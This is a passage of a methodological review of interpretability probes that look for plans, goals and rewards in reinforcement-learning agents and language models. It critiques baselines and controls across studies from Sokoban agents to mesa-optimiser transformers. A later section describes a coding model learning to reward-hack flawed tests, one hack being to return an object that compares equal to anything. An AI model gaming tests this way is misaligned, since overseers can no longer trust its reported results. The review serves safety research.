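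Widening the probes to read patches of up to 7 by 7 squares helped the baseline much more than the probes on the activations. If the network had merely spread information about the board across neighbouring squares, the probes on the activations should have gained more from the wider patches. In another agent, trained with nine layers and a single update per move, 1x1 probes clearly beat the baseline for the agent's direction only at layers 8 and 9, and for the box's direction only at layers 6 to 8, although the earlier layers mix squares in the same way.

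The best evidence comes from making the agent stand still for its first five steps. The board does not change in that time, so a probe on the observation cannot improve. The agent still updates its memory 15 times, and the same kind of 1x1 probe on that memory predicted the agent's later moves and pushes increasingly well. The extra information must have come from the agent's own computation. The decoded arrows also look like plans, because they tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets. They sometimes start with an attractive route that would block a corridor, then switch to a longer one that works.

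Bush and colleagues also probed for the reverse of each concept, that is, the direction in which the agent next leaves a square and the direction in which a box next arrives on it. These labels describe much the same routes as the originals. They resemble the matched control rewards described earlier, because they have a similar form and probably a similar difficulty. With 1x1 probes, the agent's exit direction was moderately harder to decode than its approach direction, and the box's arrival direction was slightly harder to decode than its push direction. The difference suggests that the agent encodes its routes in a particular way, and that the probes are not just good at decoding anything related to movement.

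### What the checkpoints add

Training took 250 million moves, and Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million for the first 50 million. They trained new probes on each checkpoint because the labels depend on what that version of the agent goes on to do. Most of the rise in macro F1 came early, but at 50 million moves the scores were still somewhat lower than for the finished agent.

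The changing labels make this rise hard to interpret. A half-trained agent's behaviour may be hard to predict, whatever its activations contain. If the input baseline also improved across checkpoints, some of the rise would come from more predictable behaviour. Comparing the probe with the input baseline at every checkpoint would separate these effects.

Checkpoints with better probe scores also solved more extra levels when the agent first stood still for five steps, which gave it extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues see this as evidence that the agent uses the decoded concepts to plan. The correlation is strong, but both measures could improve during training without one depending on the other.

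### Do the decoded routes steer the agent?

To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's weights for a label to the activations of chosen squares:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*_label

Here *g* is the 32 numbers for a square and *w*_label is the 32 weights the probe uses to score the label. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random probes with weights scaled to a similar size. The table shows success rates in per cent over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five trained or five random probes, with standard deviations for the random ones.

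| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained probes always did better, but probes with random weights were surprisingly effective. Success rates cannot be negative, so a standard deviation of 37.9 around a mean of 27.8 is possible only if at least one of the five random probes succeeded in 69% of levels or more. A likely reason is that part of the intervention only has to disrupt the short route, which many disturbances could do. When Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and added only the directions, the trained probes succeeded less often, especially at changing the agent's own path.

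Results on a second set of levels are harder to explain by disruption, because the intervention has to make the agent do better than usual. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its entrance, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. The agent solves none of the 200 levels without extra thinking steps, but solves most of them with enough extra steps. Adding the right directions let it solve levels without those steps. But at layer 2, adding only the box's direction worked no better than random weights, although box directions were easiest to decode there.

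In other agents too, a layer's probe accuracy does not always match how well interventions there change behaviour. In the nine-layer agent, probes for box directions were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions on box routes worked much better at layer 6. In a memoryless feedforward network with 24 blocks, interventions on both kinds of route were very successful at the first layer, even though probes were more accurate at later layers.

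Together, these results are good evidence that the Sokoban agent represents its future route and uses it. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans, but they do not claim that it encodes its reward. One could study how the plans relate to the objective by training a second agent on the same levels with a different reward, such as one for pushing boxes into corners. Routes might well be decodable from both agents, with only the destinations depending on the reward.

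### A Craftax agent whose next goal is often obvious

The Craftax agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that reads a series of recent observations. It trained for a billion steps and earned rewards for achievements in gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes on its activations predicted its next achievement, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next visible square it would interact with. These probes were highly accurate, but so were linear probes on the raw observation. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

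The experimenter concluded that the activations contained no information about goals beyond what was in the observation, and that the agent did not seem to represent explicit goals. The probing result is too weak to support these conclusions. What the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the best next step clear, so a probe on the activations can do little better than the observation baseline. The two could tie even if the agent computed its next goal and stored it in one activation, rather than only reacting to its surroundings. A better test would use moments when the observation is consistent with several goals, or give the observation to both probes, as in conditional probing.

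The failed steering is separate evidence with a similar weakness. If a nearby cow predicts that the agent will hunt a cow, a probe trained to predict the hunt may find a direction that represents "a cow is nearby". Adding that direction could fail to change the agent's goal even if the agent represents its goal somewhere else.

Both studies used the raw observation as a baseline, but the Sokoban baseline was easier to beat because it used only a patch of the board, while the labels could depend on pushes many moves ahead. Bush and colleagues also ran one test with the whole observation as the baseline, predicting the agent's action one to ten steps later from all the activations in a layer. The probe on the activations did only slightly better than the baseline. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent does not plan by listing its actions in order. The margin may also have been small because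 this probe had to learn 10,240 weights from one example per move, whereas the 1x1 probes had 64 examples per move for their 160 weights.

Other board games show how much the form of the input matters. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives the whole position as input, so a probe for a chess concept has to outperform one trained directly on the board. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello from a list of earlier moves. Probes can recover the state of the board from its activations, which the list of moves does not show directly. But the board state is a fact about the game rather than an objective, and Othello-GPT would need to track it whether training rewarded legal moves or winning ones.

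### Moving a goal by copying weights

The second part of the Craftax experiment compared models, so the objective, which is fixed within any one model, could vary. The experimenter made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps on a different reward. The twelve rewards included ones for killing cows, making torches, gathering coal and placing stone on water. A heavy penalty discouraged changes to the weights. The experimenter then took the weights that had changed most in a copy and transplanted only those into the original agent.

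Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, from the fully retrained copy was enough for the original agent to do as well as that copy on the new reward. When given the top 1% of weights from the copy trained to make torches, the agent began making torches. Transplanting two sets of weights at once usually produced an agent that pursued both goals.

A small change in the weights can therefore redirect this agent, but this does not show that the original agent stored its objective in those weights. The penalty discouraged changes to the weights during training, so the small number of changed weights is partly a product of the method. The selected weights also reflect the difference between two agents, which could involve any step from noticing a cow to attacking it. A transplant also made the agent place stone on water, which the normal game does not specifically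 reward, so a transplant may add a goal that the agent did not have before.

The experimenter is unsure whether the weights evaluate actions against particular goals or only strengthen reflexes, such as mining coal when it is in view. There was no sign of a general mechanism that could pursue any goal it was given.

Retraining on the same reward with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, far more than chance would predict. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped a lot with those for hunting skeletons, so the changes were unlikely to be arbitrary. However, some weights may change a lot in any retraining, so the useful comparison is whether copies trained on the same reward share more changed weights than copies trained on different rewards.

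Further controls would be easy to run. One could transplant an equal number of randomly chosen weights, or the most-changed weights from a copy retrained on the original reward. One could also disable the "cow" weights in the original agent and check whether it stops hunting cows but still gathers coal, which would test whether it relies on those weights to hunt cows. The retrained copies would also make good twins for the earlier probes, because a copy rewarded for cows and a copy rewarded for coal should have different next goals given the same observation.

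### An optimiser inside a small transformer

Von Oswald and colleagues make the bolder claim that training led transformers to develop an internal optimiser with its own objective. They call it a mesa-optimiser, a term from Hubinger and colleagues.

In their simplest task, each sequence consists of lists of numbers *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. A matrix *W* turns each list into the next, with some added noise. The transformer has to predict the next list. Every sequence has a new random *W*, so the transformer cannot memorise one and must work it out from the sequence so far. The natural method is to look for the matrix Φ that best explains the steps already seen, by minimising

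*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖*sᵢ*₊₁ − Φ*sᵢ*‖²

This is the proposed mesa-objective. It differs from the training objective, which is the transformer's average prediction error over all sequences and depends on the transformer's weights. The formula for *L* is the same for every sequence, so a probe cannot be trained to detect the formula itself. Von Oswald and colleagues instead looked for intermediate quantities that an optimiser would compute.

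With a small penalty on the size of Φ, whose strength depends on λ, the best prediction is

Φ̂*sₜ* = (Σ *sᵢ*₊₁*sᵢ*ᵀ) × (Σ *sᵢsᵢ*ᵀ + *I*/λ)⁻¹*sₜ*

The part after the multiplication sign is called the preconditioned input. The part before it is the matrix produced by one step of gradient descent on *L*, starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 1. A network that has already computed the preconditioned input therefore needs only one gradient step to reach the best prediction.

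This example uses single numbers instead of lists and leaves out the noise and the penalty. If the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, the first part is 4 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 40. The preconditioned input is 2 / (8² + 4²) = 0.025. Their product is 1, the correct next number in the halving sequence.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer, without the usual softmax function, can carry out one gradient step, and that a stack of such layers can approximate the preconditioned input more and more closely. If trained transformers work this way, the preconditioned input should become easier to decode in later layers. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and sequence position, and found this pattern in both simplified and standard transformers. The next list, *sₜ*₊₁, also became easier to decode in later layers and later in the sequence.

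The probes for the next list are weak evidence. The transformer was trained to predict that list, and its final layer outputs the prediction directly, so any network that does the task well will pass this test at the final layer. Improvement from layer to layer shows that the network refines its prediction gradually, which many algorithms do. Improvement along the sequence doesn't distinguish between algorithms either, because a longer sequence gives any of them more to learn from.

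The preconditioned input is a more distinctive target, but it needs an input baseline, which von Oswald and colleagues did not report. The target is *sₜ* multiplied by a positive definite matrix, so it always points at least partly in the direction of *sₜ*. A linear probe given only *sₜ* would have some success at predicting it. That baseline would be the same for every layer, so it could not explain why the score improves with depth, but it might explain much of the score at any one layer.

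The closest thing to a control for this was a second set of transformers, trained on sequences that all shared one fixed *W*. These transformers could store *W* in their weights, so they didn't need to infer it. Probes for the preconditioned input did much worse on them and barely improved with depth. Like a twin trained on another reward, the second set had the same architecture and kind of input as the original, so neither can easily explain why the probes did better on the original transformers. Testing both sets on identical sequences would make the comparison cleaner.

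### Evidence beyond the probes

Probes are hardly necessary for a transformer with one simplified attention layer, because researchers can read its learned weights directly. These weights almost exactly match the ones that von Oswald and colleagues had worked out for one step of gradient descent. The model's prediction error also matches that of the gradient descent step.

The findings for deeper networks are less clear. In a six-layer simplified transformer, the weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. But von Oswald and colleagues found the resulting formula hard to connect exactly to their proposed algorithm, so they turned to probes. They also found that standard transformers with three and seven layers had almost the same prediction error at each point in the sequence as three and seven steps of the algorithm.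 This match is more impressive because they had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers.

One rival explanation is an induction head, a mechanism that searches the sequence for earlier items similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. This works poorly when the lists are long, because close matches become rare, and it depends on the softmax function to pick out the best match. When von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it, performance hardly changed for long lists, except when they replaced the first layer. The first layer seems to copy each item next to the one that follows it, which an optimiser also needs. Probes support this, as the previous item became decodable from the first layer's output during training.

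These results make it unlikely that an induction head fully explains how the model does this task, but they do not rule out other iterative ways of solving the same least-squares problem. Two such methods could have similar errors after each step, and both might compute something close to the preconditioned input as an intermediate result.

It is also debatable whether the network has an objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, who require a system to search through possible outputs or plans. Least squares has an exact formula, and a network that approximates the formula layer by layer could be described as calculating an answer or as minimising *L*. It can do either without computing the value of *L*.

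Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the proposed objective through behaviour. After training, they gave the transformers sequences of the form *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on, in which each *y* depends on the *x* before it but each new *x* is random. A learner that minimises *L* would try to fit even the step from *y*₁ to *x*₂, which a sensible learner would ignore, because *L* counts every consecutive pair. The transformers partly learned the task, but their error first rose and then fell to a level above the best achievable one. Ordinary least squares fitted to all consecutive pairs produced a similar curve. Like moving the coin away from the corner, this test separates what the model seems to optimise from what the task requires, and the model's behaviour fits *L*. Any method that learned from every consecutive pair might make similar mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence for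 the objective than for gradient descent.

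## What have such probes found about rewards and goals in language models?

Language models are hard to probe for rewards and goals because the text they read often states the answer outright, and because pre-training teaches them about praise, difficult questions and software tests before they receive any reward. Four studies have presented probe results as evidence about a language model's rewards or goals, but in each the input could explain much of the probe's success. A fifth project trained models to seek an arbitrary emoji, and its controls come closer to isolating the effect of the reward.

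### Feedback measured as a distance between words

Marks and colleagues wanted to measure how accurately fine-tuned models had learned their rewards. Their sentiment reward adds up the ratings of individual words. The researchers call what a model learns from the reward a "learned feedback pattern" and define it as the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's activations.

They took film reviews that contained a rated word and swapped that word to make three versions, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They ran the fine-tuned model on all three, recorded the activations at the swapped word in the five layers that had changed most during fine-tuning, and passed them through sparse autoencoders. If A(*w*) is the result for the word *w*, the probe's targets are

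*y*(great) = +‖A(great) − A(okay)‖

*y*(awful) = −‖A(awful) − A(okay)‖

rescaled to the range of the reward. A linear probe learned to predict *y* from A(*w*), and the researchers compared its predictions with the words' ratings.

These targets do not isolate what fine-tuning changed. A distance is never negative, so the sign comes from the researchers, who already know which word is positive. Only the size of the distance comes from the model, and such distances also exist in the base model and in an untrained network. Two words can be far apart because one is rarer. The relevant quantity under Marks and colleagues' own definition is the difference between the fine-tuned and the base model's activations on the same word, which the targets do not use.

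The predictions hardly agreed with the ratings. Marks and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.093 for Pythia-160m (*p* = 0.014), so the probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly. It was 0.042 for Pythia-70m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125m, and neither was significant. Their only baseline, a regression with random weights, scored −0.037, but it does not replace probing an untrained network or the base model.

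The same probes gave 76 to 92% of words the right sign. Marks and colleagues suggest that the exact ratings are too fine-grained for the probes to recover, but this can't fully explain the results. For Pythia-160m, the probe got the sign right for 82.4% of positive words and 90.6% of negative ones. With equal numbers of each, these accuracies would give a tau of about 0.36 even if the probe ordered words with the same predicted sign at random. However, the sign accuracies and the reported taus may come from different words. The correct signs are also weak evidence, because the researchers put the signs into the probes' targets.

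In two further experiments, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned four models to prefer helpful and harmless answers, and separately fine-tuned the same four models to prefer toxic ones. They had another language model rewrite passages to be more or less harmful, and trained a linear classifier on the fine-tuned models' activations to distinguish the two kinds of rewrite. The classifier was 99.90 to 100% accurate on the models trained for harmlessness and 99.80 to 99.90% accurate on the models trained for toxicity.

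This amounts to an accidental twin experiment, because the two sets of models had opposite rewards. The classifier did equally well on both once the researchers swapped its labels, so its accuracy cannot show which kind of text training rewarded. The base models would very probably give the same result. A classifier on word counts might too, since harmful and harmless rewrites tend to use different words. Frank's null probes showed that a perfect score is easy to get on two obviously different kinds of text.

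Marks and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model only in an appendix, using GPT-4's descriptions of autoencoder features and a different sentiment reward. For the fine-tuned Pythia-70m, 21 of 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the base model. The researchers doubt that the base model has so many features for film opinions, because they computed the activations on film reviews, where a feature for any negative opinion would look like one for negative opinions of films. The same doubt applies to the fine-tuned model's count.

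*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* trained linear probes on both an instruction-tuned model and its pre-trained version to predict how strongly the model prefers various tasks. The same layer, halfway through the network, worked best in both. The model preferred maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the topic. If probes score nearly as high on the pre-trained version as on the tuned one, they may be detecting little more than the topic. A probe on the base model would be easy to add. For the sentiment reward, the best comparison would also include an otherwise identical model trained on the permuted lexicon.

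### Neurons that predict a correct answer

A reward for correct answers varies from question to question, so a probe can look for a model's expectation of success. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report that before a model has written anything, fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer are enough to predict whether it will answer correctly. A "neuron" here is one of the numbers in a layer's output. They call the selected ones value neurons, after brain cells that represent how much an animal values something.

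The value V(*s*) of a partly written answer *s* is the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. Xu and colleagues' probe is an MLP that estimates V from the activations at each token. They train it so that each estimate agrees with the next one and the last estimate agrees with the result, by making these differences small:

δ*ₜ* = V(*sₜ*) − V(*sₜ*₋₁) while the model is writing

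δ = *r* − V(*s*) at the end

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first formula leaves out a discount factor very close to 1. To find the value neurons, they rank the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting them to the probe and drop the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC for predicting success stays roughly the same even when only the top 1% remain.

#### How much does the question give away?

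Models fail more often on hard questions, so a probe that predicts success can do well by detecting difficulty from the wording. Xu and colleagues include one baseline for this, the length of the question. Across four models and two benchmarks, the average AUC was 0.67 for value neurons and 0.62 for length. Value neurons did better in six of the eight comparisons. The two exceptions were both with Qwen3.5-0.8B, where length scored 0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500 (500 competition math problems) and 0.65 against 0.63 on ARC (school science questions).

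The margin is small, and the comparison favours the value neurons because their figures use the best proportion of neurons in each case. Each figure is also noisy. The standard error of an AUC on MATH500 is about 0.06 if a fifth of the 500 problems served as test data, as the settings indicate. A classifier trained on the words of the question would be a stronger baseline than length, since it could also recognise the branch of mathematics.

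Xu and colleagues argue that their training method makes the probe less likely to rely on fixed properties of the question. That may help once the model has started to write, but before then the question is the only text the probe can draw on. They found higher AUCs, mostly above 0.8, at the end of the answer. By then the probe can also draw on the finished answer, and they report no baseline that uses the answer's text.

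A model's expectation of success should depend partly on how difficult a question is, but a probe can learn to detect difficulty even if the model has no such expectation. A test could use questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. Both models get the same text, so a general sense of difficulty cannot predict which one will succeed. If a probe on each model predicts that model's own results better than the other's, the activations contain information specific to that model.

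The claim that the information is concentrated in a few neurons also needs a control. Xu and colleagues do not report how well a random 1% of neurons would do. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1% is about 36 neurons. If question length affects most neurons a little, almost any 36 might be enough to estimate the length.

#### What happens without these neurons

Xu and colleagues took a Qwen model trained on maths with reinforcement learning and set the top 1% of its value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH500, which was 75.2% before any neurons were zeroed. The next-token column is for neurons they selected in the same way, but with a probe trained to predict the next token. Wanda is an existing method for finding important parts of a network from the sizes of its weights and activations.

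| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

The model clearly depends on the value neurons, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to value. In many language models, a few neurons have very large activations on nearly every input, and setting them to zero pushes a layer's output far outside its normal range. Large activations also have more influence on a probe, so the ranking may favour those neurons. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this confound and note that the selected neurons might change if the probe were trained on a different set of the model's answers.

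Some of their results are evidence against the confound. The next-token probe ranked neurons the same way but selected almost entirely different ones, which were dispensable. In an appendix, they tested four established ways of finding unusually large or influential activations, but only in layer 2. Zeroing the activations found this way lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

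None of these comparisons uses neurons with the same typical activation as the value neurons. A simple alternative is to replace each value neuron's activation with that neuron's average, which removes the information the activation carries but keeps its usual size. The next-token probe is also an imperfect comparison, because its label changes with every token while the chance of success changes slowly. A probe for another slowly changing label, such as the subject of the question, might select many of the same neurons as the value probe.

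Xu and colleagues compared results across tasks and took the differences as evidence that the neurons are specific to reward. Zeroing them in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 40.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 16.0 points on ARC. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, rising by 3.6 points on one and falling by 3.0 on the other. Differences in answer length could produce the same pattern. If the damage gave every token a 0.5% chance of ruining the answer, a 200-token solution would survive 37% of the time and a five-token factual answer 98% of the time. Copying a long passage would be a useful comparison, because it takes many tokens but doesn't require an estimate of success.

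They describe these interventions as preliminary. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent preregistered replication, but do not give its results.

#### The same neurons before reinforcement learning

Some value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning, though one would expect that training to create them if they encoded its reward. Xu and colleagues trained value probes on the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two models that different teams had made from it by reinforcement learning. Of the 36 or so top neurons in the base model, about 16 were also among the top neurons in each trained model, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The two trained models shared slightly fewer with each other, about 14.

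The neurons therefore largely predate the reward, as Xu and colleagues also conclude. Pre-training may have taught the model to recognise when an answer is likely to be right, or the probe may be finding neurons that reflect difficulty. The overlap does not favour either explanation. Both trained models started as copies of the base model, so they would also share its unusually large activations.

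#### Predicting changes in the chance of success

A second probe predicts δ, the change in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. Xu and colleagues estimate the true change by having the model finish the answer several times from each paragraph break. They call the neurons this probe relies on "dopamine neurons", because dopamine cells in the brain respond to unexpected rewards.

The predictions were weak. In the 7-billion-parameter model, their rank correlation with the true changes averaged 0.28 across layers, although the test included only paragraphs where the chance of success changed by more than 0.3. Using the probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step still raised average accuracy on MATH500 across three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the best other method.

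Unlike the seven other methods, the probe was trained on estimated changes in success, so the improvement may come from these labels and not from anything special about the activations. The comparison lacks an input baseline, which would be a text classifier trained on the same labels.

### A map of a grid that is already in the prompt

Arghal and colleagues give GPT-OSS-20B a prompt that contains a whole grid world as text, with a letter marking the goal. They instruct the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Their probes therefore look for a goal set by the prompt, which may be unrelated to what the model's training rewarded.

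The probes read activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, which are the same for every grid. They also receive the coordinates of one square, and predict whether it contains a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal, or lies outside the grid (grids vary in size). An input baseline would be nearly perfect, because the prompt shows what each square contains. The activations cannot improve on that, so the experiment can only measure how much of the grid the model has carried forward to the end of the prompt.

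Overall accuracy is a poor measure even of that. The last two columns below show the calculated accuracy of a fixed map, with walls around the edge and open space everywhere else, on a completely open grid and on a maze without loops. The maze calculation assumes the usual layout, in which single passages join rooms on every other square. The experiments used grids ranging from completely open to mazes without loops.

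| Grid size | Linear probe | MLP probe | Fixed map, open grid | Fixed map, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 20.3 | 72.4 | 95.9 | 79.6 |
| 9 × 9 | 28.7 | 69.4 | 97.5 | 75.3 |
| 11 × 11 | 31.6 | 74.7 | 98.3 | 71.9 |
| 13 × 13 | 27.6 | 70.7 | 98.8 | 69.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 39.1 | 69.0 | 99.1 | 67.1 |

On an 11 × 11 example grid from Arghal and colleagues, the fixed map labels 106 of the 121 squares correctly, or 88%. It would probably beat the MLP on average at every grid size, although it depends only on the size of the grid. The MLP scores lower partly because it labels many squares around the goal as the goal. Arghal and colleagues give 39.1% as the linear probe's average accuracy, but this seems to be its accuracy on the largest grids alone.

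The location of the goal gives better evidence. The square that the MLP ranks as most likely to be the goal or the agent is correct around 80% of the time in the smallest grids and 20 to 40% in the largest. A random guess among the inner squares of a 15 × 15 grid would be correct 0.6% of the time. The activations at the end of the prompt therefore contain approximate locations for both.

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the linear probe's low accuracy that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The design of the probe does not allow this conclusion. For a square at (*x*, *y*), the linear probe's score for class *c* is

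*w_c*·*h* + *a_c* *x* + *b_c* *y* + *k_c*

The activations *h* are the same for every square in a grid, so they raise or lower a class's score by the same amount everywhere. The decoded map can have at most five regions, one per class, with straight borders whose slopes are the same for every grid. Such a probe cannot decode a ring of walls around an open space, whatever the activations contain. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fair test.

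Another useful control would be to probe for a symbol that is not the goal. In some of the behavioural tests, the grid contained a key but no door, and 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves took it closer to the useless key. If probes can locate that key as well as they locate the goal, they are detecting symbols in the prompt, and the goal is not special in the decoded map.

#### Distance to the goal and planned moves

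Other probes predicted the number of steps to the goal, with an R-squared between 0.36 and 0.47. Larger grids have longer routes, so a probe can do moderately well by detecting the size of the grid. For randomly placed agents and goals in open grids of the five sizes, size alone gives an R-squared of about 0.27. Walls lengthen routes, especially in large grids, so a baseline that used grid size and wall density might come close to the probes' R-squared.

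The plan decoder has a similar problem. Arghal and colleagues compare its predictions with random guessing among four moves, which is right 25% of the time for one move and 0.4% for four in a row. Their four-layer decoder got the next move right 40.3% of the time before the model reasoned and 53.9% afterwards. It got the next four moves right 13% of the time before and 9% afterwards.

A decoder can beat random guessing without finding a plan. If the activations encode only that the goal is up and to the left, the decoder can narrow the next move to two options and, in an open grid, be right about half the time. If the agent tends to keep going straight, the following moves are even easier to predict. A suitable baseline would give the same decoder the true positions of the agent and the goal in place of the activations. For activations taken after the model has reasoned, the baseline should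 also include the reasoning text, which often states the next move.

Arghal and colleagues had their decoder output all ten moves at once to keep it from planning the moves itself, since it then cannot use its first prediction to choose the second. But standard decoder layers let the ten positions exchange information before they produce their outputs, so the decoder can still make its moves fit together.

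#### Do the agent's mistakes fit the decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's moves with the decoded map. If the agent has a wrong idea of the grid, a move that looks bad on the real grid might be good on the grid it represents. They found that 42 to 74% of suboptimal moves, depending on grid size, would have been optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

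Some of these matches must be luck. In open space, two of the four moves usually bring an agent closer to a goal, so an inaccurate map will often make a bad move look optimal. Consistent with this, the share was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in mazes. One could estimate how many matches are luck by adding random errors to the true map until it was as inaccurate as the decoded one. All the agent's moves taken together fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded map at every grid size.

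The February 2026 version of the paper reports no input baseline, untrained network or control task. Probing an untrained copy of GPT-OSS-20B would be particularly informative, because its attention layers would also mix information from the whole grid into the last tokens.

### Knowing how to cheat a test

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed a model while it learned to exploit a flawed reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests that its programs passed. The tests had three weaknesses, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, showed whether a program solved the problem. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests and less than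 10% of the complete ones.

Hacking became common after about 164 training steps. To find out whether the model had learned about the flaws earlier, Beigi and colleagues showed it the same set of problems and candidate programs at each checkpoint. They asked it whether each program solved the problem, whether the program would pass a limited set of tests, and whether it could pass such tests without solving the problem, and if so, how. Two other language models scored each reply from 0 to 5.

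They also recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model replied. At step 200, they averaged the activations for questions with high-scoring replies and subtracted the average for questions with low-scoring ones. This gave one direction for each of the three questions:

*v* = mean(*h* | score ≥ 4) − mean(*h* | score ≤ 1)

On held-out examples, these three directions predicted high-scoring replies with AUCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85. With shuffled labels, the AUCs were near chance, and a direction for success at coding did worse than all three. When one kind of exploit was held out, the three directions still had AUCs of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81.

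#### What the scores measure

The scores depend on how clear and specific a reply is, not on whether it is right. A reply to the first question gets full marks for a clear verdict with concrete reasons, even if the verdict is wrong. This matters because the model's verdicts changed during training. At step 40, the model treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning. At step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were incorrect. The first direction predicts whether the model will give a clear opinion about the program, which is different from knowing whether the program works.

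The program is in the prompt, so a classifier might predict the scores from the text. This is easiest for the third question, where a good reply describes the program's exploit and the score is usually low if there isn't one. A search for the exploit's code might predict many of these scores. The result for held-out exploits shows that the directions rely on more than the exact code, but a text classifier might also use other signs, such as a program that is suspiciously short or unrelated to the problem. Beigi and colleagues don't report a text-classifier baseline, and shuffled labels cannot replace one.

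A stronger baseline would be a different language model that reads the same prompts. In the study of privileged information, a model with only the text did as well as one with access to the activations. If activations from an unrelated coding model predict the scores equally well, the scores reflect the programs more than anything the trained model has learned about its reward.

#### Did the knowledge come first?

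Beigi and colleagues applied the three directions to earlier checkpoints, and the results suggested that the directions emerged at steps 22, 43 and 96. The model's replies passed their threshold slightly later, at steps 27, 47 and 103. They infer that the internal representation appears first, then the replies, then the hacking.

The gap between activations and replies is only four to seven steps. The two are measured on different scales, so slightly different thresholds could remove the gap. The directions also come from step 200, so a weak result at step 10 may only mean that the model used a different direction at that point. Training new directions at every checkpoint, including the model before reinforcement learning, would test this.

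The gap between the replies and the hacking is much larger, so the order is more convincing there. Beigi and colleagues calculated the share of hacks for which the model's replies scored at least 4 on all three questions. Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37% for those with a high share and 5% for those with a low share.

However, both measures rise as training continues. Of two checkpoints with little hacking, the one with the higher share is probably the later one, and so closer to the point where hacking increases sharply. The number of training steps might predict future hacking just as well, and would be an easy baseline to add. Beigi and colleagues also found that the share explained 77% of the variation between checkpoints in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. They acknowledge that a common trend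 could produce such a fit, and rely instead on the finding that the share rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did.

#### Knowledge of a flaw without exploiting it

At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them on different rewards. These copies are close to the twin models needed to test a probe for an objective. When the reward came from the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% of programs to 3%, but the share of hacks on which the model gave three high-scoring replies hardly changed, going from 0.74 to 0.71. With random rewards, that share fell to about 0.15.

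The replies therefore show what the model knows about the flaws, whether or not it exploits them. In support of this, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest share, 0.82, but hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, a model can represent a reward without having it as a goal.

Beigi and colleagues report no activation results for the retrained copies. If the directions predicted the scores equally well in a copy that had stopped hacking, they would be tracking this knowledge rather than the reward the copy was trained on. Testing the copies trained on random rewards would show whether the activations also lose the information when the replies get worse.

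### An arbitrary emoji as the reward

Language models already have associations with sentiment, correct answers and software tests before fine-tuning. Researchers can avoid this problem by rewarding something meaningless. *How's it going* summarizes work at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, in which researchers trained language models to move through a maze of emoji. The models gained reward for reaching a triangular ruler and lost it for reaching a card index, while a receipt was neutral. The researchers chose emoji with similar emotional associations so that any effect would come from the reward.

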